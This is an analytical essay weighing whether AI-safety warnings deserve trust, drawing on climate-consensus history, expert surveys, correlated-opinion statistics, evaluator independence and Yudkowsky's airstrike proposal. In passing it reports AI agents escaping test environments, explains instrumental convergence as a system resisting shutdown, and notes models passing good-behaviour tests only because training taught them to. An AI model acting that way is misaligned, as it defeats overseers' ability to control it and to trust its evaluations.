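Crichton wanted policy based on hard science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was already publishing regular reviews of the research for governments, and its conclusions became firmer as evidence accumulated.

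| IPCC report | Conclusion about human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural |
| 1995 | The evidence suggests a "discernible" human influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most recent warming (a chance of 66% to 90%) |
| 2007 | "Very likely" (over 90%) |
| 2013 | Humans are "extremely likely" to be the main cause (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | Human influence on warming is "unequivocal" |

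When Crichton accused believers in climate change of hiding how weak their evidence was, the latest report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had openly allowed for up to a one in three chance of being wrong. The panel had also started out doubtful in 1990, which it would have had no reason to do if its members were believers who ignored facts.

In 2013, John Cook and colleagues examined the abstracts of nearly 12,000 climate papers. About two thirds took no position on the cause of warming, and 97% of the rest said that humans were contributing to it. This answered people who said that scientists were evenly divided, but not Dyson, who had pointed out that majorities are sometimes wrong. A count also could not show whether social pressure had produced the agreement.

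The physicist Richard Muller, who distrusted the existing temperature records and checked them, was more persuasive on that point. Crichton had proposed that officials pay more than one group to do the same research. Muller rebuilt the records from the raw data, partly with money from a foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist who opposed climate regulation. In 2012 Muller announced that the warming was real and that humans had caused almost all of it.

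Telling the public about the consensus has had modest effects. In 2024 Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. Reading that 97% of climate scientists agree raised people's estimates of that agreement by almost half a standard deviation. It raised their own belief in climate change by a tenth of a standard deviation or less and had no direct effect on their support for public action.

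Changing the messenger may help more with people who distrust the usual ones. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian, has spent years speaking to churches and Christian colleges. Her faith makes it hard to claim that she believes in climate change because she lacks a religion. She appeared with a retired Air Force general and a former Republican congressman in online advertisements that Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested on Republicans in two congressional districts. After a month, Republicans there were several percentage points more likely to understand that warming is happening, harmful and caused by humans.

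None of this prevented a partisan split. In 1997 about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The parties moved apart as the IPCC's wording went from "discernible" to "very likely". The talk of religion can't explain much of the split, since industry campaigns and the parties' own leaders also contributed, and Ramaswamy's "climate cult" came fifteen years after the gap had opened.

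### Writers who connect climate and AI

Three days after Jacob Coxon resigned, the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) placed his warning beside quotations from Ehrlich and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Ehrlich's prediction failed. But the Thunberg quotation gives five years as the deadline for ending fossil fuel use, so humanity's survival past that date doesn't refute it. Her claim was still extreme, and most climate scientists do not predict human extinction.

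The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* calls AI warnings "the climate template" and says the people issuing them have made them impossible to disprove. It also says employment data already contradict them, but the same claim can't be both impossible to disprove and contradicted by data. The data concern Senator Bernie Sanders's warnings about jobs, and even if they showed that no jobs had been lost, they wouldn't be evidence about whether AI could cause extinction.

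The environmentalist Bill McKibben used the climate precedent to support warnings about AI. The Dossier quotes him as saying that, since the world ignored early warnings about the climate, it would be smart to "actually think this one through". That is a fair reason to listen to a warning but not to believe it, because the world has also ignored many false ones. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) goes further by borrowing the word "denier". Steven Pinker, a psychologist who accepts climate science but doubts that AI will cause human extinction, had already objected to that label when Émile Torres accused him of denialism about AI. *A Response from Steve Pinker to Salon's Hit Piece on Enlightenment Now* (Pinker, 2019) argued that 97% of climate scientists accept climate change, while the AI threat was hypothetical and most AI researchers dismissed it.

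In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) asks when a warning's resemblance to apocalyptic stories should count against it. He thinks it should count a little, because people enjoy such stories and may accept them too easily. But he thinks people who merely enjoy a prophecy rarely act on it. In a 2012 poll, 8% of people worldwide said the world would end that December, yet few seem to have taken out large loans they would never have to repay. Climate scientists, by contrast, gather evidence under hostile scrutiny, and some have decided not to have children. Levy concludes that a taste for apocalypse doesn't explain their views, and that it is too soon to judge the AI experts.

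Levy's test of behaviour shows whether people are sincere more than whether they are right. Coxon gave up valuable shares, and some of the Millerites, who expected the world to end in the 1840s, gave up their businesses. The other half of Levy's test, the scrutiny of evidence, is more useful.

### How far the comparison holds

Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958, when the air contained 315 parts per million. By 2008 it contained 385. Warming also does its damage gradually, so scientists can check a forecast for 2100 against what has happened by 2026. Researchers can measure the abilities of AI models too, and they have seen agents escape from test environments, but extinction can't happen gradually. Much of the case for the risk therefore depends on personal estimates, which nobody can derive from a graph like Keeling's. *Will We All Go Together When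 We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes a scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, and notes that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three.

A forecast can be credible before any trend confirms it if the theory behind it is good. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. His figure was too high, but he was right about the direction because carbon dioxide absorbs heat, which can be measured in a laboratory. According to the central theory of AI risk, a capable system will find money, computing power and its own survival useful for almost any objective. Researchers can look for such behaviour in current models, but they disagree about how far the results apply to much more powerful ones. They also have no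 accepted equation for calculating the probability of extinction from those results.

AI researchers also agree less than climate scientists do, though more of them are worried than Pinker supposed in 2019. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half of the 1,580 researchers in a 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe. Climate scientists agree that warming has already happened, which is a stronger kind of agreement than a shared worry about a possible catastrophe.

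Exxon's own scientists predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, as Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023, but the company publicly cast doubt on it. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, say publicly that their products could kill everyone. A warning that goes against the speaker's interests is usually good evidence of sincerity, but Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that this one also advertises the technology's power. Alexander replies that the same people gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. That is strong evidence that they did not invent the danger to sell AI.

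## When a cult charge bears on trust in experts

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe the way Charles Keeling measured carbon dioxide, so any estimate depends on someone's judgment. In September 2026, CBS News reported that a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Listeners can't check that figure, so they have to decide how far to trust the researcher, and the researcher's surroundings are relevant to that decision.

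### Arguments and estimates

People in AI safety also offer arguments that a listener can check for herself. The best known is instrumental convergence, the theory that almost any objective gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and protect itself. A system can't finish its task after someone switches it off, so a system that plans ahead has a reason to stop them, whatever the task is. A listener can look for a gap in this reasoning, for example by asking why engineers couldn't include obeying a shutdown order in the task. Whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on whether the theory's inventor runs a high-control group.

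Many estimates of AI risk combine an argument with somebody's judgement. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds AI far more capable than people, a 50% chance that such a system then seeks power its makers never intended, and a 25% chance that nobody can stop it. Multiplying these gives 10%. A listener can check the multiplication and ask whether the steps leave anything out, but she has to take the three numbers on trust. If all the researcher's friends say 25% for the last step, he may have drifted towards their figure without noticing. If the right figure is 5%, the answer falls to 2%. Evidence of social pressure is therefore a reason to doubt his numbers, but not the structure of the calculation.

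An OpenAI employee who posts on Twitter as "roon" has judged the group and the ideas separately. In an exchange on 13 September that Gyges reproduces, someone asked him why leading people in AI rarely engage in public with arguments from people like Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Roon replied that they were "so deep in their sex cult and their high horse" that they didn't know how hard they had made it to take them seriously. He then called Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century" and said he took him quite seriously, although he had to suppress an "immune reaction" to do so.

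Roon gave no evidence for the first remark, but it is consistent with the second, because one is about a social circle and the other is about one man's thinking. Either could still be wrong. Gyges, who doesn't want these people to make policy, says this pair of opinions is extremely common. If that's right, many people in the industry despise the group but still consider its arguments.

### How many opinions a hundred people have

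Advocates often cite the number of people who share their fear. That number is weaker evidence when those people learned the view from the same few books and websites, because if those sources are wrong, most of their readers will be wrong in the same way.

Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose *n* people each estimate something, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same error. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

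effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance, which measures how widely errors scatter. If each person's error has variance σ², the average of *n* unrelated errors has variance σ²/n, because high and low errors partly cancel out. Errors that people share don't cancel, and the variance of the average rises to (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Setting this equal to σ²/m and solving for *m* gives the effective number. For a hundred people:

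- If ρ is 0.05, the effective number is 100 / 5.95, or about 17.
- If ρ is 0.2, it is 100 / 20.8, or about 5.

Recruiting more people soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, a million people count as no more than five independent ones.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, every pair of opinions is equally correlated, and the listener takes a simple average. Real communities have clusters, so it matters where the opinions come from. A hundred people in one group with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent opinions. If the same hundred came from five unrelated groups of 20, with that correlation only inside each group, they would be worth between nine and ten independent opinions.

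The formula also assumes that errors fall on both sides of the truth. If a group's culture adds ten percentage points to everyone's estimate, the average will be ten points too high no matter how many people contribute.

Nobody knows ρ for estimates of extinction, so 17 and 5 are only illustrations. Agreement alone doesn't reveal ρ, since ρ measures shared errors and people may agree because they are all correct. A researcher could roughly estimate it by checking whether, in forecasts that have come due, people in AI safety tended to miss the same developments in AI by similar amounts.

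Language models are an extreme example of agreement that comes from shared sources. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers a survey question about extinction or a similar loss of power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is probably better evidence of what people have written about the risk than of the risk itself.

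A critic can make this point about AI safety without calling it a cult. Shared reading is enough to produce correlated errors, and it is also common in university departments and investment firms. Pressure to conform would strengthen the correlation, so a cult charge can properly affect how much a listener trusts the group's estimates when there is evidence of such pressure.

### Choosing between experts

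The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who can't follow a technical dispute should choose between the experts. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) he proposed looking at five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each side gives, and how well it answers the other side's
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what independent assessors think of the experts, including their qualifications
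- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

A cult charge bears mainly on the experts' biases and on how strongly their agreement supports a claim. Goldman's example was a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. They would repeat his claim just as readily if it were false, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own statement. In the formula, ρ is 1, so any number of followers count as one person.

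Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objected in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people who depend on a source seldom depend on it so blindly. They may have good reasons to trust it, watch for signs that it is wrong, and reject claims that conflict with other things they know. Their agreement is then some evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a follower would accept 90% of a leader's true claims but only 60% of the false ones, because she catches some mistakes. When she accepts a claim, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Ten followers who check separately would raise the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 times. If all ten check by reading the same website, the factor is closer to 1.5.

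Lackey's objection fits the formula, since a hundred people with a correlation of 0.2 still count for nearly five times as much as one. It also gives reason to ask whether members of the AI safety movement check what they hear and speak up when they find a mistake. On the second point, the ten effective altruists who criticised their movement anonymously did so because they feared losing their funding. If a member finds an error and keeps quiet, a listener may mistake the silence for agreement.

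People with ties to the movement disagree openly about the size of the risk. Alexander cites Paul Christiano, who put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who says there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Both are well above Alexander's own estimate. Obedient followers of a guru would give more uniform answers, though all three estimates are high.

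Goldman's tests can also conflict. In a 2022 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%. AI experts gave 3%, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. A listener who judges by track record should favour the superforecasters, but they earned their records on questions that were mostly settled within a few years, and they gave these estimates before ChatGPT was released. A listener who judges by knowledge of the subject should favour the other two groups, though the specialists in existential risk are also the most likely to share the movement's sources.

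### What AI researchers think

Asking AI researchers in general is a good way to find opinions that depend less on the AI safety movement. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Every respondent estimated the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome and answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

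| What the question asked about | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, after machines outperform people at every task | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within a hundred years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 10% | 51% |

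The last row is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution. Extinction through losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means, yet its median was twice as high. Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would surpass people. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but those asked about every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues acknowledge these effects and warn that AI experts are not experts in forecasting. The answers are therefore poor evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 20%, but good evidence that concern about extinction extends well beyond Yudkowsky's circle.

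Only 15% of the researchers contacted for the survey took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to answer. If the other 85% were only half as likely to give an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance, the share among everyone contacted would be 22%, compared with 38% among those who answered. That is still too many to dismiss as a fringe. A self-selected audience can be much less typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event gave a median risk estimate of around 50% before it began.

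The survey's organisers have ties to the movement, since Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method by pointing out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that respondents were paid. It also reports that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman AI had the same 5% median as everyone else, so committed believers can't have produced the result. But people who have hardly thought about a question are not giving an expert judgement on it, and may be repeating a number they have heard.

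Critics suspect surveys of AI researchers of bias in both directions. Scientific American published an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Both could be right, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also fear it more.

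The field looks much calmer when researchers are asked a different question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Only 3% mentioned existential risk when asked to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%), and 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. About 4% of those invited took part, so bias could affect this survey at least as much as the one by Grace and colleagues.

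O'Donovan and colleagues call their result a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. It shows that extinction is not most researchers' chief concern, but it doesn't contradict the earlier survey, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction one day and still worry more about fraud this year. In the 2023 survey, too, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

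Researchers' concern has not faded since then. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and more than half put the risk at 10% or higher. According to Alexander, 72% also wanted society to give safety research more priority. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

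### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10% of those contacted. Their answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other treating it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety's ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

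Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the correlation was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. A critic could also explain the correlation by saying that people learn a group's vocabulary when they join it. That knowledge wouldn't show that the group is right, just as theologians' greater knowledge of theology doesn't settle whether God exists. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in which Field also took part, so some of the correlation may reflect membership of a community.

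The survey included a small test of Field's explanation. Respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and then rated the same statements again. Their opinions barely changed, and Field found no statistically significant effect. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, reading a warning should have made some difference, although a few minutes' reading teaches people little about the subject. The result doesn't support the critic either, because it doesn't suggest that these arguments easily persuade people who hear them. Researchers could teach sceptics the main arguments and objections over several weeks, outside the movement's social circle, and see whether they changed their minds.

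### The same test for AI companies

The July letter from employees of leading AI companies, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatories and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. The signatories work for rival companies, but they read the same papers and can move from one company to another, so their opinions may not be independent. If the correlation between their opinions is 0.05, they count as about 20 independent opinions. If it is 0.2, they count as about five, hardly more than a hundred signatories would.

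Some leaders of AI companies also draw on the same sources as the movement. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many of these leaders in artificial general intelligence, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Alexander points out that Dario Amodei was debating strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Amodei and Yudkowsky therefore don't count as two people who reached the same fear independently.

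Company staff may also share blind spots that outsiders don't have. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may know better because they use systems the public hasn't seen. Or they may expect explosive growth because their colleagues do and their shares would gain from it. Interviewing academics with access to unreleased models, and former employees who no longer hold shares, would help show which explanation is right.

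A listener who discounts warnings from company staff for these reasons should discount their reassurances too. If a hundred employees say a new model is safe, they have probably all relied on the same internal tests, and their pay may depend on the model's release. One outside evaluator who runs different tests could add more information than another hundred employees. Publishing the results would let people check them without trusting either side.

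## Sorting real faults from dismissal

An essay about the AI safety "cult" may put a documented case of abuse next to a rumour, a fair complaint about evidence and a joke about Harry Potter. Readers who accept or reject the whole essay will get some of these wrong. Four questions help to separate them:

1. What specific fact does the critic allege?
2. Is it true, and of whom?
3. Which of the four conclusions would it support: that the claim about AI is false, that it needs no answer, that the speakers' word deserves less weight, or that the speakers should not shape the law?
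4. Would the same fact disqualify any other lobby or profession?

For example, Duncan describes a ceremony called Secular Solstice, which nearly 500 people attended in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. A choir of 28 sang, the chandeliers dimmed one by one, and the organiser told the room, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The allegation is specific, and some attendees worked for organisations that build AI or try to contain it. But it supports none of the four conclusions. Many Christians attend a Holy Week service where candles are put out one by one, and few people think this makes them unfit to advise a senator.

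Duncan, a software engineer, published his essay on 16 September 2026, eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. SE Gyges posted the first version of "AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult" that evening, and the blogger Venkatesh Rao published *EA Safety* (2026) the next day. The more serious allegations in the three pieces fall into four kinds, which need different remedies.

| Allegation | What it could support, if true | Remedy |
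|---|---|---|
| A group mistreats its members | Keeping the people responsible out of positions of trust | Investigation |
| Advisers hide money or influence | Giving their word less weight | Disclosure |
| Nothing could refute the warnings | Giving the estimates less weight | Better evidence |
| A proposal accepts violence | Opposing the proposal, whoever made it | Rejection of the proposal |

### Mistreatment of members

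Duncan's best-documented example concerns the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops. In 2019 CFAR admitted that it had lent legitimacy to a man who faced what it called credible allegations of abusing two former partners, and that it had not responded adequately. Duncan's follow-up essay, *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), answers readers who called his first essay a long ad hominem. He says the movement claims both that its members should be trusted to keep AI safe and that AI will probably kill everyone. He calls looking into the record of someone who asks for trust "a reference check", and he argues against the second claim separately.

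He is right to separate the two claims, but a failure is evidence mainly about the people responsible for it. Duncan writes that "they" failed to build safeguards in their own living rooms and now want to write safeguards for everyone else. CFAR's staff ran workshops, and most of the people now drafting audit rules for AI models never worked there. If CFAR asked to run a programme for young researchers, its admission would be a good reason to refuse or to insist on outside supervision. It is a much weaker reason to distrust an engineer who tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

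Churches and universities have also mishandled complaints of abuse. Legislators still listen to bishops on poverty and professors on physics, but they have good reason not to let a diocese investigate itself. The same treatment would suit CFAR and similar groups. An investigator from outside the community would hear from people who left as well as people who stayed, and would publish the findings.

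Gyges's phrase "sex cult" could mean that adults in Berkeley live in communes and have several partners, which is nobody else's business. It could also mean that people with power coerce others into sex, which would be the most serious allegation in any of these essays and would need names, dates and witnesses. In the September thread, Gyges (2026) calls this part easy to explain because "they post about it constantly", but writing openly about one's sex life is not an admission of coercion.

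Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese summary of Duncan's first essay, says that sexual relationships and power overlap so much in the community that some people can't refuse an advance without losing their whole social circle. An investigator could check this by finding out who controls jobs, housing and grants, and whether they have sexual relationships with people who depend on their decisions. Many employers forbid managers to date the people they supervise, so a similar rule here would not single out rationalists.

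### Money and influence

Gyges concludes that "these people shouldn't make policy," and the main example is that Eliezer Yudkowsky has advised Senator Bernie Sanders. The thread adds that Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research and Daniel Kokotajlo also attended the meeting, and that each depends on a funder with ties to effective altruism. The meeting was not secret, since Sanders himself posted a video of his conversations with AI experts in March 2026. Gyges concedes that Yudkowsky's influence isn't hidden, and thinks people get away with denying it because it sounds so mad.

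Viewers of the video may not have known about the funders, and disclosure would have been enough to fix that. The House of Representatives already requires outside witnesses to disclose certain federal grants and foreign payments. Extending the rule to private donors would cover researchers funded by Andreessen Horowitz as well as those funded by Dustin Moskovitz. Disclosure would also help with another of Gyges's examples. In 2013 the blog of Yudkowsky's institute called Dario Amodei a member of the effective altruism community, and Amodei now says he is not a member. He may have changed his mind, and a reporter can ask him when and why.

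This is not enough to support Gyges's conclusion. Yudkowsky talked to Senator Sanders, but Sanders decides how to vote. Greenwood suggests a better reason for keeping some people out than their beliefs or private lives, which is that they lack relevant experience. American officials regulated drones through a long, dull process, with advice from experienced aviation safety experts and aeronautical engineers. An agency can ask all applicants for relevant experience without asking where they live. But it would have trouble deciding what counts as relevant, because aviation engineers had decades of crashes to study and nobody has comparable experience of losing control of an advanced AI. A sensible agency would probably hire from several fields, including computer security, nuclear inspection and AI safety.

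Duncan asks who checks the outside evaluators who test AI models. By his rough calculation, someone who works with 150 people in each job and changes jobs every few years will have about 600 colleagues in a decade. If each of them has another 600, that makes 360,000 people, roughly the number of engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Everyone in the industry is therefore about two connections away from everyone else, and Duncan doubts that evaluators from such a close network can be independent.

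Duncan admits that the calculation ignores overlap between these circles. It is also too broad, because it applies equally to engineers who think AI safety is nonsense. If being two handshakes from a company disqualified someone from checking it, nobody in the region could check any technology company. Duncan then asks who is checking whom if a company's safety researcher is sleeping with someone at its evaluator. That would be a real conflict of interest, but he names no such couple.

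The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that no AI company own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. Joe Bak-Coleman looked into the forum's members and, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), named people who had moved between them. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on the board of METR and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman also named Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

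These facts are specific and easy to check, but they are not equally serious. Dattani's two positions connect one evaluator to another, which makes each less likely to notice the other's mistakes. Hedley's old job connects an evaluator to a company it might evaluate. Neither connection is evidence that anyone has changed a result.

Members of the project referred Bak-Coleman to their detailed standard on independence, and he replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) with a list of loopholes. He says the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the company being evaluated, past consulting and pending job offers. He also says the standard is lenient about family and friends and lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret. His example is an invented evaluator who gives his shares in a company to his sister, takes money from their father's charity,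 and considers a well-paid job at the company while evaluating it.

This complaint passes the fourth question easily, because accountants already follow such rules. In the United States, an accountant can't audit a public company in which his spouse owns shares, and if a company hires a senior member of its audit team to run its finances, the same firm usually can't audit it again for a year. AI evaluators could adopt similar rules and publish their donors' holdings. Where disclosure isn't enough, people can divest, as Dan Hendrycks did from Gray Swan during the fight over SB 1047. Nobody has to settle whether evaluators belong to a cult before taking these steps, though Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that critics had been attacking them for their ties to effective altruism.

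Influence can also be hard to see because it happens in private. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the field excluded the public "by design", preferring closed meetings with researchers, executives and policymakers. Other lobbies work the same way, so this doesn't disqualify AI safety in particular. But it weakens the movement's complaint that the public misunderstands it. Publishing a record of such meetings would take little effort.

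Another of Duncan's charges about influence fails on the second question. He connects the rationalists to Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wanted to abolish democracy, and says Yarvin's ideas reached the vice president's office. But JD Vance sided with Trump when Trump called fears about AI a hoax. According to Huxiu's summary, Peter Thiel, who funded both Yarvin and the rationalists, now counts Yudkowsky among the "legion of the Antichrist". If Yarvin's ideas have any influence in the White House, it is on people who oppose AI safety.

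### Claims that nothing could refute

Rao says at the start of his essay that he has known rationalists for nearly twenty years and counts some as friends. He is interested in how they reason. He groups effective altruism, rationalism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry as the "EA formation", and says people in it are good at stating uncertainty in numbers but bad at doubting the assumptions behind them. A forecaster may carefully move from 80% to 60% without asking whether the question makes sense, or whether people in another discipline or culture have noticed something that the model can't represent.

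Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, and she thinks there is an even chance that the model is wrong. If her best alternative gives 1%, her overall estimate should be (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 1%) = 5.5%. She can therefore quantify some of her doubt about the model, contrary to what Rao implies, but only for alternatives she has thought of. Rao's complaint is about the alternatives she hasn't thought of.

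Rao's description is hard to test because it is unclear whom it covers. He says that membership doesn't matter and that the formation includes anyone whose philosophy of action comes from a recognisable set of ideas, so he could leave out anyone in AI safety who does question the assumptions. The fault he describes also occurs outside AI safety. Economists who weigh the costs and benefits of a new road report precise figures while taking for granted what counts as a benefit. Governments still employ economists, but they also consult engineers and the people who live along the route. This is a reasonable model for the checks and balances Rao wants on the formation's growing power.

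Some people in AI safety agree with critics who say the evidence is inadequate. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent", and says that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or falsify. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour only because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of auditing companies' safety claims, since there is so little yet to audit.

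Duncan goes further and calls estimates of extinction "vibes with a percent sign", because there is no record of similar events to compare them with. Yet he also puts extinction by AI in the same category as a planet-killing asteroid, as too improbable for governments to build their whole agenda around. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. If nobody can measure the risk from AI, Duncan can't know that it is similarly small.

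Nor is it true that all the warnings are impossible to check. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November put the chance at "maybe 20%" that AI would prevent people from living normally within a year, because they were dead or enslaved or because of the surrounding chaos. Suppose a reader thinks Shlegeris and a sceptic who says 1% are equally likely to have the right figure. If the year passes normally, the probability that Shlegeris had it right falls from 50% to

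0.8 / (0.8 + 0.99) = about 45%

One quiet year changes the figure little, but if both repeat their forecasts annually and five years pass normally, it falls to about 26%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made a prediction that will be easier to judge, which is that an AI able to match the research staff of an AI company will arrive sometime in 2027. If no such AI arrives by the end of that year, that would count against the group's forecasts of the pace of AI, though its arrival would not show that extinction follows.

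Gyges's thread contains a claim that is much harder to refute. Gyges argues that debating people in AI safety "barely matters" because they will return to the apocalypse as soon as their critic stops paying attention. On this account, a member who concedes the point still counts as a believer, since the concession won't last. Gyges could make the claim testable by saying how long a member would have to go without mentioning the apocalypse to count as persuaded.

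### Airstrikes and nuclear risk

In March 2023 *Time* published an essay by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide, indefinite ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to agree on the ban and to track sales of the specialised chips that training requires. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, other countries should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

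In the passage on nuclear weapons, which Gyges reproduces, the essay says that diplomats should make preventing extinction by AI a higher priority than preventing "a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. The essay proposes conventional strikes, not nuclear ones, but accepts that striking a data centre in a nuclear power or one of its allies might start a nuclear war.

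Wil Perkins, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrongly said that Yudkowsky wanted "literal nuclear strikes". Gyges says that Yudkowsky advocated risking nuclear war to stop AI research anywhere on Earth. Gyges is right about the risk, but the proposed ban would cover large training runs and not, for example, a student's experiment on a laptop. Yudkowsky replied that he had not called for a nuclear first strike. He said that laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that a writer who proposes one should say so openly instead of using euphemisms.

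His candour makes the proposal easier to judge. Suppose enforcing the ban would add two percentage points to the chance of a nuclear war that killed 4 billion people, an average loss of 80 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, the ban would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least one percentage point to save as many. Someone who puts that chance at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in 2022, must reject the ban, because even if it worked perfectly it couldn't lower the risk by a full point. Someone who puts the chance at 50% might accept the ban. Perkins similarly said that the essay looks insane to anyone without a high estimate of doom.

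Other objections don't depend on the probability of extinction. A threat to bomb data centres might encourage governments to hide them. Without Security Council approval, a strike on a country that had never signed the agreement would be hard to justify under the United Nations Charter, which otherwise allows force only in self-defence. And a government that has lost one data centre can build another, so the strikes might have to continue for decades.

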